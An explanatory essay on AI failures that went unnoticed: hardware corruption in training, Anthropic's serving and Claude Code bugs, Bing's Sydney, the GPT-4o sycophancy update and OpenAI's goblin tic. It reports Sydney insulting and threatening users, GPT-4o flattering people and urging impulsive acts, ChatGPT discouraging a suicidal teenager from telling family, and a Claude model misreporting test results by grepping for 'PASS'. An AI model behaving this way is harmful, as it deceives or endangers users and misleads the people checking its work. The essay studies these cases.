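Other researchers insert errors deliberately so they can choose when and where the errors occur. Altenbernd and Wiesner did this with models of up to 1.3 billion weights in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (2026). Some errors caused NaNs or brief jumps in the loss, and others changed the weights permanently. The researchers limited the damage by repeating the latest training step when an update looked suspicious.

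*TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found that errors that occur while the model is making predictions had the most lasting effects when they affected the calculations that determine which earlier tokens the model attends to. Protecting these calculations and monitoring for other errors slowed training by 1.65–6.76%.

Such results depend on how realistic the artificial errors are. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) notes that studies that insert errors through software rely on hypothetical patterns of corruption. It instead simulates faults in the logic gates of a data-centre GPU.

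### What happened to real models

There seems to be no public case of silent corruption making a released model noticeably worse. The strongest sign that it could comes from Meta, where engineers discovered some corruption only through model evaluations, so the errors had affected the model's measured abilities before anyone found the cause. But Salpekar and colleagues don't report how much the scores fell or whether any released model was affected.

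Jumps in the loss are weaker evidence, since unusual training data or unstable settings can also cause them. ByteDance once restarted a run ten times from the same checkpoint and saw jumps in six of the attempts, at different steps. This pointed to hardware, because a software bug would usually cause a jump at the same step each time. Ma and colleagues showed that a smooth loss curve doesn't rule out corruption either. Finding out whether corruption had harmed a particular large model would be extremely expensive, because a company would have to train it again on healthy hardware and compare the two.

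The lost time is much better documented. According to Zheng and colleagues, engineers at ByteDance suspected software first because hardware faults are rare, and often spent days or weeks looking for bugs that didn't exist. Error messages could also mislead them. In one case, a GPU corrupted a table that assigned tokens to different parts of a model, and the program crashed later, at a line of code that was correct.

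Software bugs can produce the same symptoms as faulty hardware (a compiler fault, for instance, can make a model pick wrong tokens), so suspecting software is often reasonable. Meta's figures are a reason to also consider hardware early. In the job on 32,000 GPUs, software bugs caused 48 interruptions, not many more than the 37 from numerical problems and silent corruption. When the loss jumps, ByteDance now first replays the work to check for faulty hardware, which has cut the time engineers spend locating a faulty GPU from several days to less than an hour.

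## Serving faults that users noticed first

A model's weights stop changing when training ends, but its answers can still get worse. Serving, the work of running a finished model for customers, takes a lot of software. When someone sends a message to a chatbot, several things happen:

1. A router passes the request to one of several groups of servers, which may have different chips and settings.
2. A program puts together the text that the model will read. This includes the system prompt (standing instructions from the developer), the stored conversation and the new message.
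3. The chips calculate a score for every token in the vocabulary, rounding numbers as they go.
4. A selection program turns the scores into probabilities and picks a token. The servers repeat the last two steps until the reply is complete.

A fault in any of these steps changes the answers while the model stays the same. Users see only the reply, and a bad one may be due to chance, because its words are selected partly at random. According to Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the same question can get different answers even when developers turn the randomness off.

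Users often complain that a model has got worse. According to The Decoder, users accused OpenAI in 2023 of making GPT-4 "dumber". OpenAI denied making major changes, and many people blamed rising expectations, since users notice more flaws once the novelty wears off. In April 2024 users said the same of Anthropic's Claude 3. Jason Clinton of Anthropic replied that every server loaded the same frozen file and ran the same software, and that he saw nowhere "where drift could happen" (Willison, 2024). When complaints returned that August, Anthropic said in a statement quoted by Willison that its initial investigation had found no widespread issues. These replies may well have been right, but a frozen file guarantees consistent answers only if everything around it also stays the same.

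### Three overlapping faults in 2025

In early August 2025, some users again reported that Claude's answers had got worse. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), these reports were hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback. The company began investigating in late August, when the complaints had become more frequent and persistent, and found three separate faults.

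| Fault | Began | Models affected | Main fixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Router sent requests to the wrong servers | August 5 | Sonnet 4 | September 4–18 |
| Servers gave unlikely tokens a high probability | August 25 | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | September 2 |
| Selection program lost the most likely token | August 25 or 26 | Haiku 3.5, possibly Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 | September 4–12 |

The routing fault sent some short requests to servers set up for a coming version of Sonnet 4 that could read up to a million tokens at once. It affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On August 29, a routine change in how Anthropic spread work among its servers sent many more requests the wrong way, and the share peaked at 16% during one hour on August 31. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server.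 Anthropic didn't explain in its postmortem why those servers gave worse answers, or how much worse the answers were.

The routing was also "sticky", so follow-up messages usually went to the same wrong server. Suppose 1,000 people each send 20 messages, and 0.8% of all messages go to the wrong server. If the router chose a server separately for each message, about 150 people would get at least one bad reply. With perfectly sticky routing, eight people would get 20 bad replies each and the other 992 would get none. Those eight would be certain that something was wrong, but nearly everyone they asked would disagree.

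The fault in the second row of the table had the most visible symptoms. Someone who asked a question in English might find a Thai greeting in the middle of the reply, and programmers sometimes got code with obvious syntax errors. Anthropic traced these errors to a wrong setting on its TPUs, a type of chip designed by Google.

### How the most likely token disappeared

The selection program doesn't choose among all the tokens, because an absurd one would occasionally win. It sorts them by probability, so that p₁ ≥ p₂ ≥ p₃ and so on, and keeps the smallest number m for which

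p₁ + p₂ + … + pₘ ≥ P

where Anthropic usually sets P to 0.99 or 0.999. It then draws one of these tokens at random, in proportion to their probabilities. This is top-p sampling. A separate setting, the temperature, controls the amount of randomness, and at zero the program should always take the most likely token.

Sorting is slow on chips built for multiplication. In *A Faster Generalized Two-Stage Approximate Top-K*, Samaga, Yerram and colleagues (2025) report that finding the largest 2% of the values in a language model's layer took 27 times as long on a TPU as the multiplication that produced them. Anthropic therefore used a faster approximate search, which Chern and colleagues introduced in *TPU-KNN* (2022). To find the K most likely tokens, the program divides the tokens into buckets, keeps only the most likely one in each, and sorts those.

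Suppose a model is continuing "The capital of France is" and the program wants the top three of six tokens:

| Bucket | Tokens and probabilities | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Paris 0.90, a 0.04 | Paris |
| 2 | the 0.03, banana 0.003 | the |
| 3 | Lyon 0.02, now 0.007 | Lyon |

The true top three are "Paris", "a" and "the". The search returns "Paris", "the" and "Lyon", because "a" shared a bucket with "Paris". This error is harmless, since "Paris" still has about a 95% chance of being chosen from the three. More buckets make such collisions rarer. To find an average share r of the true top K, the program needs about (K − 1)/(1 − r) buckets. The standard function in JAX, Google's library for numerical computing, sets r to 0.95 by default, so a search for the top 50 needs about 980 buckets.

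The most likely token always ranks first in its bucket, so the method as designed never drops it. Anthropic's system dropped it because of a bug in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip. The bug made the search return completely wrong results for some batch sizes and model configurations. If the search had returned "a", "the" and "Lyon" in the example, "Paris" would have had no chance of being chosen, and "Lyon" would have had a 22% chance instead of 2%.

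In December 2024, Anthropic engineers found that the company's TPU servers occasionally dropped the most likely token at temperature zero, and they added a workaround. In August 2025 they traced the problem to rounding. The model calculated probabilities as 16-bit numbers, but the compiler converted some steps to 32 bits because the chip processes 32-bit numbers faster. For example, a top probability of 0.4507 rounds to about 0.4512 in the 16-bit format. If one step records 0.4512 as the highest value and another compares the unrounded 0.4507 with it, the most likely token falls short and is dropped.

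The engineers rewrote the selection code to remove this mismatch. Believing they had fixed the root cause, they also removed the workaround, which had been hiding the compiler's bug in the approximate search. Their reasoning was sensible, because the rounding problem was real and explained what they had seen in December. But both faults could produce the same symptom, so finding one did not rule out the other.

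The compiler bug was also hard to reproduce, because the same prompt could work in one request and fail in the next. The result depended on which operations ran before and after the search and on whether debugging tools were on. Heavy monitoring similarly lowered the error rates of ByteDance's faulty GPUs. Anthropic eventually switched to an exact search, which had become fast enough to use, and accepted a small loss of efficiency.

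### Why the evaluations missed the faults

Users were already complaining when the routing fault affected fewer than one request in a hundred. If all of those requests had failed, a model that normally solves 80% of its tasks would have scored 79.4%, a drop too small to distinguish from chance variation between runs. The actual drop was even smaller, because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. For example, a model that was prevented from writing "Paris" and wrote "a" instead can continue with "city called Paris".

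By August 31 the routing fault was large enough to show up in a test, but only if the test's requests went through the same router as customers' requests. Anthropic later promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems to catch such errors, which suggests it had not been doing so. It also admitted relying too much on noisy evaluations. Complaints jumped on August 29, the day of the routing change, but staff didn't immediately connect the two because they had no clear way to match complaints to recent changes.

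Anthropic gave privacy as another reason for the delay. According to the postmortem, quoted in Willison (2025), the company's rules limit engineers' access to conversations, especially those that users have not submitted as feedback. Most users would want these limits, even though they contributed to the delay.

Anthropic serves Claude on three kinds of chip, and each fault had different effects on different platforms, which made matters worse. The routing fault affected fewer than four requests in a million on Google's cloud service. People who compared notes could therefore contradict each other even when all their accounts were accurate.

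On September 9 the company announced in its status log, *Model output quality* (2025), that it had resolved two issues, and thanked users for detailed reports that had helped isolate them. Three days later it added that one of the issues had also affected Opus 3. Users' complaints about that model had matched the known symptoms of the compiler bug.

Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations, tests on production systems, and faster tools for investigating user reports. The programmer Mike Hearn objected that the company was relying on evaluations but seemed to lack ordinary unit tests (small automatic checks of single pieces of code), according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). A unit test could compare the approximate search with an exact one and fail whenever the top tokens differed. Such a test would be useful, but it could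 have missed this bug unless it also reproduced the right batch size and surrounding operations.

This is one of the better-documented ignored glitches. The fault was small at first, users reported a decline, Anthropic has explained why it did not act on their reports sooner, and removing the faults ended the incident. It is not known how many of the early complaints came from the routing fault. It was then affecting 0.8% of requests to one model, so it may have caused only a minority of them. Anthropic's head of reliability, Todd Underwood, said the service also had capacity and reliability problems in July and August, which gave users other reasons to be unhappy.

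### Three changes to Claude Code in 2026

The next incident involved the software around the model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on April 23, 2026, traced a month of complaints to three changes in the company's products, mainly Claude Code. The changes did not affect customers who used the models directly through the company's API.

The earliest change was a deliberate one to Claude Code's effort setting, which controls how long the model reasons before it acts. In February the default for the new model, Opus 4.6, was high, and some users found that the model thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort was much faster and slightly less intelligent for most tasks. On March 4 the company made medium the default and explained why in a message inside the program. Users soon complained that Claude Code seemed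 less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people left it on medium, and on April 7 the company reversed the change.

Anthropic had measured the loss beforehand, so this was closer to an accepted risk than a glitch. The decision it announced also made the product less intelligent, though the company says it never intentionally degrades its models. Both statements can be true because the model's weights stayed the same, but users judge the product by its answers.

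#### The bug that cleared earlier reasoning

The March 26 change did contain a glitch. Claude's earlier reasoning normally stays in the conversation, available as a record of why it made an edit or ran a command. To save money and time, the servers also keep a processed copy of the conversation, called a cache. They delete the cache when the user has been away for a while, so they must process everything again when the user returns. To shorten that reprocessing, Anthropic decided to clear old reasoning once from any session that had been idle for more than an hour.

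A bug made the program clear Claude's older reasoning on every turn for the rest of the session. If a programmer returned from lunch and asked for a repair that took ten steps, Claude kept only its most recent block of reasoning at each new turn. If the programmer sent another message while Claude was using a tool, the program discarded even the reasoning from the task in progress. Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had acted as it did, so it repeated itself and chose odd tools.

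The shortened conversation also no longer matched the cached copy, so the servers had to process more text at each turn. Anthropic believes this explains separate complaints that customers were using up their allowances too quickly. People might reasonably have treated these complaints and the forgetfulness as unrelated.

The bug passed reviews by several people and automated tools, as well as unit tests, end-to-end tests, automated verification and everyday use by Anthropic's staff. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle, which a short test would not include, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. One tested message queuing and ran only inside the company. The other changed how Claude Code displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so staff missed it even when they tested the public version. Finding and confirming the cause took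 more than a week. Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10.

During the investigation, Anthropic also gave the faulty code to its AI review tool. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had all the relevant code, but Opus 4.6 missed it.

#### A limit of 25 words

On April 16, with complaints still under investigation, Anthropic released Opus 4.7 and added a line to Claude Code's system prompt. Opus 4.7 tended to write a lot, so the line told it to use at most 25 words between tool calls and 100 in a final response, unless a task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no decline.

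Staff then removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. In one evaluation, the length limit had lowered the scores of both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 by 3%. Anthropic withdrew the limit on April 20. InfoQ (2026) described this too broadly as a 3% drop in quality, since the figure comes from a single evaluation. Running many evaluations will sometimes turn up a drop by chance, but the same drop in two models makes chance a less likely explanation. Anthropic concluded that the limit had hurt coding in combination with other changes to the prompt.

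### The complaint about February

The best-known complaint came from Stella Laurenzo, a director in the AI group of the chip maker AMD, who reported on GitHub on April 2 that Claude Code had become unusable for complex engineering since its February updates. Her report covered 6,852 sessions and 234,760 tool calls from January to March. It drew more than 2,200 reactions within days, according to VibeCodeHQ's *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse*. Agent Hypervisor's *Thinking Depth Regression* (2026) credits Ben Vanik with analyzing the data.

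The logs showed that the average number of times Claude read code before making an edit fell from 6.6 to 2, according to Claw Times. The team also had a script that flagged when Claude stopped too early, avoided responsibility for a problem or asked for needless permission. It flagged nothing before March 8, then about ten cases a day until the end of the month.

Another part of the analysis estimated how much Claude was thinking at different times of day. LongPort reports typical estimates of 423 characters at 17:00 Pacific time and 373 at 19:00, which were presented as a hint that Anthropic was reducing thinking when its servers were busy. This evidence is weaker. Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, replied on Hacker News as bcherny that a recent change had hidden the model's thinking from the display without reducing it. Saved transcripts no longer contained the full reasoning, so an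 analysis of them could wrongly conclude that Claude was thinking less. People may also do different work in the evening.

Cherny's reply doesn't explain the fall in code reading, which is directly visible in the logs. Anthropic's postmortem explains at least some of the trouble in March. The jump on March 8 came four days after the company lowered the default effort, and the bug that cleared reasoning began on March 26. The length limit can't have contributed, because it came two weeks after the complaint.

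In *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, benvanik (2026) wrote that January had been as expected, February "started sliding" and March was a complete loss. The changes in the postmortem don't explain the decline in February, because the earliest dates from March 4. One possible cause is adaptive thinking, which Anthropic introduced for Opus 4.6 on February 9. It lets the model decide how long to think on each turn, and a model that often thought less could seem worse without any bug. The change of model could have had the same effect, or the team's work may have become harder.

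The January baseline is also incomplete, because Claude had deleted that month's detailed logs, leaving only summaries. The evidence for the decline in March is therefore stronger than the evidence for the slide in February. Running the same engineering tasks with the January and February versions would help settle the question, but neither side has published such a comparison.

### What users had that the tests lacked

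Several reasons for delay were the same in both incidents. Anthropic found early complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation, and its evaluations did not reproduce the problem. Overlapping changes affected different groups of users at different times, so the overall decline looked vague and inconsistent.

Anthropic's 2025 promises may still have helped. In 2026 the company could immediately confirm that the servers running the model were working properly, which had taken weeks to establish the year before. But the promises mostly concerned the model and its servers, and the new faults were in the product built on top. Anthropic has since promised to have more staff use the exact public version of Claude Code, run a broad set of evaluations for every change to its system prompt, and release risky changes gradually.

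Users can find rare faults that evaluations miss because they send many more requests. If a fault affects one request in 10,000, an evaluation with 500 tasks has about a 5% chance of encountering it, while a million ordinary requests will encounter it about 100 times. Users also leave sessions idle over lunch and work on long projects in which a loss of memory becomes obvious. After the 2026 incident, Anthropic said that people who sent feedback or posted specific, reproducible examples had ultimately allowed it to find and fix the problems.

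Specific examples matter because general complaints arrive whether or not anything is wrong. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 on September 1, 2026, and by the next day some users were calling it "absolutely horrendous" while others defended it, according to The AI Downside's *‘Absolutely Horrendous’* (2026). Engineers can do little with that, or with a complaint about a chatbot's manners. But one user in the same discussions reported that Claude Opus had run a set of tests, searched the output for the word "PASS" and missed the tests that failed, which is behaviour an engineer can try to reproduce and compare with an earlier version.

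## Odd manners that were taken for style

Developers decide how warm, playful or blunt a chatbot should be, and users disagree about what they like, so when the tone seems wrong it is hard to tell whether anything has broken. Microsoft's first Bing chatbot was rude to a tester months before its launch. An update to GPT-4o seemed slightly off to some OpenAI staff, and later OpenAI models kept mentioning goblins.

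### Sydney

In late 2020, Microsoft began testing a chat feature for Bing in India under the code name Sydney. On November 23, 2022, a week before OpenAI released ChatGPT, a user named Deepa Gupta complained about it on Microsoft's support forum. According to Mollman (2023), in *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’*, Gupta wrote that the chatbot "became rude" after being compared to a robot. When Gupta threatened to report it, it replied that nobody would listen and that Gupta was "irrelevant and doomed". Willison (2023), in *This AI chatbot "Sidney" is misbehaving*, quotes another reply, in which the chatbot rejected all feedback because it was "perfect and superior".

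Other users added their own experiences to the thread, and one wrote that Microsoft should either remove the bot or fix it completely. The customer service representative on the forum replied that she wasn't sure she understood the post, and asked whether it was about Bing (Matsakis, 2023, *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft’s rogue chatbot ‘Sydney’*).

Microsoft released the new Bing to a limited number of users on February 7, 2023. A week later Kevin Roose, a columnist at The New York Times, talked to it for two hours. It told him that it loved him and that he should leave his wife, which left him "deeply unsettled", according to Fortune (2023). It also threatened other users. Microsoft soon capped conversations at five turns and explained that very long chats could confuse the model and produce a tone the company had not intended.

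This explanation is plausible because a language model continues the text it is given. If that text is already a long quarrel, another insult is a likely continuation. A short limit on conversation length ends most quarrels before they grow long.

#### Who read the complaint

The representative is the only person on Microsoft's side known to have read the complaint before the launch. She received it in writing eleven weeks earlier, but nothing public shows that she passed it to the people building the chatbot. Digital Trends' *Microsoft may have known about Bing Chat's unhinged responses months ago* treated Gupta's attempts to report the bot as a hint that the company knew. This is weak evidence, because Gupta was addressing the chatbot in the posted exchange.

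The thread became widely known on February 20, after Ben Schmidt of the data company Nomic found it. The day before, Mikhail Parakhin, who ran Microsoft's advertising and web services, had tweeted that Sydney had been running in several markets for a year with "literally zero negative feedback" of this kind. According to Matsakis, Parakhin later conceded that his team seemed to have missed some complaints.

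A reader's comment under an article by the AI critic Gary Marcus quotes more of Parakhin's tweet, including a possible reason. The team had been "focusing on accuracy, RAI [responsible AI] issues, security". A chatbot that trades insults with an angry user does not fit neatly into any of these categories.

Microsoft's official response was more positive. The company said that Sydney was an old code name for a feature "based on earlier models", and that insights from the tests had helped inform the new Bing. This is consistent with Parakhin's remark if, for example, the company learned about accuracy from the tests but not about tone.

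Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose that such behaviour would be "impossible to discover in the lab". He may have been right, but Microsoft had also tested the chatbot on the public, and Gupta had discovered the behaviour during that test.

#### Warnings from OpenAI

OpenAI, which supplied the technology, may also have warned Microsoft. In June 2023 The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had urged Microsoft to slow down, according to TheWrap's *Microsoft Ignored OpenAI’s Warnings of Fast-Tracking AI Tech Into Bing (Report)*. The warning mentioned "inaccurate or bizarre" responses, according to Digital Trends. Such a warning would have given someone at Microsoft a reason to look for strange replies, but it doesn't contradict Parakhin, who was talking about complaints from users.

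Microsoft and OpenAI had a joint safety board that was supposed to review new models before release. In a 2024 New York Times report, reprinted in the NZ Herald, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo said he was told that Microsoft had tested a new model in India without the board's approval. He said the board learned of the tests from a series of reports that Bing was acting strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop the wider launch.

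If this is right, the early signal got much further than a help forum. But Kokotajlo's account is second-hand and doesn't show whether Gupta's complaint was among the reports. Microsoft disputed the account. Its spokesman, Frank Shaw, said that the Indian tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model, and that a predecessor of the board had approved the 2023 release. Microsoft has said elsewhere that the joint board's review process began in 2021.

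Microsoft later confirmed that it had tested GPT-4 on Bing in India, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reports that the tests became one of the red flags that led OpenAI's board to briefly dismiss its chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023. The tests concerned the board because they lacked approval, not because of the chatbot's manners, so the dismissal wasn't a result of the glitch.

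The model that insulted Gupta has still not been publicly identified. If it was an early GPT-4, the complaint described the product Microsoft was about to launch. If it was an older model, the complaint only hinted that the next one might behave the same way.

#### Reasons to set it aside

Even someone who understood the post could have found reasons to dismiss it. Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* notes that Gupta had sworn at the chatbot and threatened to expose it, so a reader might have blamed the user. It was also uncertain whether the replies were genuine, and Mollman could not independently confirm them even after the launch.

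But provocation is a poor reason to dismiss such a report, because many people provoke a new chatbot to see what happens. Matsakis argues that executives can be forgiven for missing a few forum posts but should have expected trouble anyway. In 2016 Microsoft had withdrawn its Twitter chatbot Tay in less than a day after it began posting racist and sexist messages.

Microsoft introduced the five-turn limit about ten days after the launch, so it could probably have started with one as a precaution. The documented harm was mainly that users were frightened or insulted, Microsoft was embarrassed, and the product was less useful under the new limits.

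### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Nobody at Microsoft is known to have weighed Gupta's complaint against the case for launching. OpenAI has described how its staff weighed a similar signal two and a half years later and reached a decision.

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, on April 24 and 25, 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, or too eager to please. The model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

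Users complained at once. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* that ChatGPT told one user that a cafe serving soggy cereal had potential, although the user had suggested it as a joke. OpenAI responded on the night of Sunday, April 27, by changing the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

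#### How separate improvements added up

OpenAI trains its models on several rewards at once, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like an answer. The relative weight of each reward shapes how the model behaves. The April update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. These ratings are often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people also tend to give a thumbs-up to answers that agree with them.

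The effect of the weights is easiest to see with two rewards:

R = (1 − w) × main reward + w × user reward

Suppose someone asks about the cereal cafe. An honest answer gets 0.8 from the main reward and 0.4 from the user reward. A flattering one gets 0.5 and 0.9. The totals depend on w, the weight of the user reward:

| Weight w | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
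| 0.2 | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| 0.4 | 0.64 | 0.66 |

The flattering answer beats the honest one when w exceeds 0.375. Suppose two teams each propose a change that raises w by 0.2. Each team tests its change alone and finds that the honest answer still wins comfortably. But when OpenAI combines the two changes, w rises above 0.375 and the flattering answer wins.

These numbers are invented, because OpenAI has not published its weights, but its explanation has the same form. The company tests many small adjustments separately and then combines them. The April update also changed ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations and how recent its data was. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

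OpenAI called this an early assessment. Hill and Valentino-DeVries give a simpler and more confident account, in which staff found that they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. OpenAI could check this explanation by training the same model again without the thumbs reward and comparing the two, but it has not published such a test. The evidence about memory is even weaker. OpenAI saw memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

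#### Why the tests looked good

OpenAI had a chance to catch the problem when it evaluated the combined model before release. Its evaluations covered mathematics, coding, general chat and safety, and the safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users. No test in the release process measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's published principles for its models discouraged it and researchers at the company were working on related problems. Anthropic had developed a test for sycophancy in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

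OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small share of users and comparing their reactions with everyone else's. In these tests, it looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, direct comparisons between answers, and how people use the product. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred the new version's responses and were more likely to come back every day.

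That result was weaker evidence than it seemed, because the A/B test measured much the same thing as the new reward. If a model learns in training to get thumbs-up ratings by flattering people, the flattery will also raise its score on a test that counts those ratings. The test could show that users liked the answers without showing that the answers were good for them.

The flattery may also have taken time to notice, because one compliment is pleasant and it may take many conversations to see that ChatGPT compliments everything. OpenAI's first, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. After the release, people could also compare their conversations in public, which made it obvious that the model was praising everyone.

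#### The testers who thought it felt off

Before each release, OpenAI's experts spend time talking to the new model, in what the company informally calls a vibe check. Some said this version "felt" slightly off. According to OpenAI's postmortem, the experts did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for The New York Times, describe a more specific warning. The version, which staff called HH, had beaten several other candidates. A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, said the team thought HH was too eager to keep conversations going and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had created a Slack channel to discuss the problem as sycophancy.

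The difference between the two accounts matters for judging the decision, because a report that the model flatters people is easier to investigate than a vague feeling that something is off. Staff could have spent an afternoon asking HH about some terrible business ideas and comparing its replies with those of the previous version. If the newspaper's account is right, OpenAI had enough information to design the missing test before the release. The two accounts may also describe different people, since the company wrote only about "some" of its testers.

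OpenAI says it had to choose between good test results and the subjective impressions of a few experts. It launched the update because the users who had tried the model liked it, and later said this was "the wrong call". It did not announce the update in advance because it had expected the change to be fairly subtle.

Willison (2025) compared OpenAI's account to a good postmortem of a service failure, and thought the biggest mistake was trusting automated tests and A/B results over the testers' vibe checks. With hindsight, that is clearly right. The lesson would be a better guide to future decisions if OpenAI had also published how often its testers had disliked an update that then caused no trouble.

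OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B test results are good. The company still faced commercial pressure. In August 2025 it released GPT-5, which was less validating, and some users found it cold. In October the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

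#### Which harms belong to this update

ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, so bad advice could have reached many vulnerable people in even a few days. But HH was available to everyone for only about four days, and most of the serious harms that people have linked to ChatGPT involve a longer period or other versions.

The best-known case is that of Adam Raine, a teenager in California who began talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March 2025. The chatbot sometimes suggested a crisis line, but it also discouraged him from telling his family and finally gave him instructions for a noose. He died on April 11, two weeks before the release of HH. His parents sued OpenAI in August, and seven other parties filed lawsuits in November, according to PolitiFact. These cases concern ChatGPT's behaviour in general, so they can't be attributed to OpenAI's decision to overrule its testers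 in April.

The same caution applies to wider figures. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine went to hospital and three died. The reporters did not tie these cases to HH. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, but it took that sample after GPT-5 had replaced GPT-4o as the default. Some of those users would have been ill without ChatGPT.

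The problem began before HH. In March, Altman and other leaders received a wave of puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Altman forwarded them and asked colleagues to investigate. When OpenAI withdrew HH, it went back to a version from late March, called GG internally, which was also sycophantic. Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too flattering. OpenAI kept GG to preserve its gains in mathematics, science and coding.

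The withdrawal therefore ended the sharp increase in flattery but left a milder form in place for months. The direct, documented consequences of HH were four days of sycophantic answers and a public embarrassment. GPT-4o's broader sycophancy may have done far more damage, but it had several causes, and the testers' objection to HH was only the last of its early signs.

### Goblins

The next odd habit in OpenAI's models was far less harmful, and the company traced it in more detail. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and staff began checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked them to include those words in the check. The use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175%, and "gremlin" by 52%.

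OpenAI writes that the prevalence of goblin mentions "did not look especially alarming" at the time. A word can remain rare even after a large percentage increase. If one reply in 10,000 had mentioned a goblin before, an increase of 175% would raise that to fewer than three in 10,000. OpenAI has not published the actual rate. A single "little goblin" in an answer could also be charming, and no ordinary evaluation would mark the answer down for it.

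The count showed only how common the word was, not why a new model used it nearly three times as often. Staff returned to that question months later, when GPT-5.4 brought a bigger increase that users also noticed.

#### The "Nerdy" personality

This time the analysis divided the mentions by type of user. ChatGPT users could choose a personality, and one option, "Nerdy", had a system prompt that told the model to be playful and to enjoy the strangeness of the world. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. The rate of mentions per response was about 78 times higher with Nerdy than in all other settings.

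The prompt explained some of this, since a playful writer might well mention goblins, but not why the number grew from one model to the next, so staff suspected the training. They used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to compare outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. One reward stood out because it scored the outputs with creatures higher in 76.2% of the audited datasets. OpenAI had designed that reward to encourage the Nerdy personality.

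Comparing answers to the same task was sensible, because some topics might prompt both mentions of goblins and high scores. It still doesn't prove that the reward favoured the word itself, since answers with goblins may have been more playful in other ways that the reward favoured. Either way, the model learns to use the word more often.

#### How the habit left its setting

A third of the mentions of goblins appeared in replies without the Nerdy personality, although OpenAI had applied the reward only when that personality was in use. Staff therefore tracked the words during training, with and without the Nerdy prompt, and found that mentions increased by nearly the same proportion in both cases.

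Suppose that goblins appear in one in 100 Nerdy replies and one in 10,000 others. If training triples the first rate to three in 100, the second can also triple, to about three in 10,000, because the same weights produce both kinds of reply. The prompt influences what the model writes, but it doesn't confine the effects of training to replies written under that prompt.

The reuse of outputs gave the habit another way to spread. Developers often take text that a model wrote during reinforcement learning and use it as examples for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate the examples it receives. OpenAI describes a loop:

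1. The reward favours a playful style.
2. Some of the high-scoring outputs contain a goblin.
3. The model produces more outputs with goblins.
4. Some of these outputs become examples for supervised fine-tuning.
5. The model learns from the examples to use the word still more readily.

A small preference in selecting training examples is enough to make a word spread, even if nobody notices the word or wants more of it. Suppose that 1% of a model's outputs contain the word "goblin", and that the developers keep 60% of those outputs for the next round of training but only 50% of the rest. The word will then appear in about 1.2% of the training examples. If each new model imitates its examples exactly and the developers repeat the procedure, the share will reach about 6% after ten rounds.

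Reusing a model's answers as training data can also spread a habit beyond the setting where it began. During reinforcement learning, the goblins appeared in answers to a prompt that asked for a nerdy mentor. If developers reuse such an answer as an example of a good reply to an ordinary question, the model learns to mention goblins there too. Removing the original reward then doesn't remove the habit, because the model still learns it from the examples.

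#### Why GPT-5.5 inherited it

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and mentions of goblins and gremlins fell in GPT-5.4. The company removed the reward that favoured them and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 was already in training by then. A search of that model's fine-tuning data found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It also identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as tics, while most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

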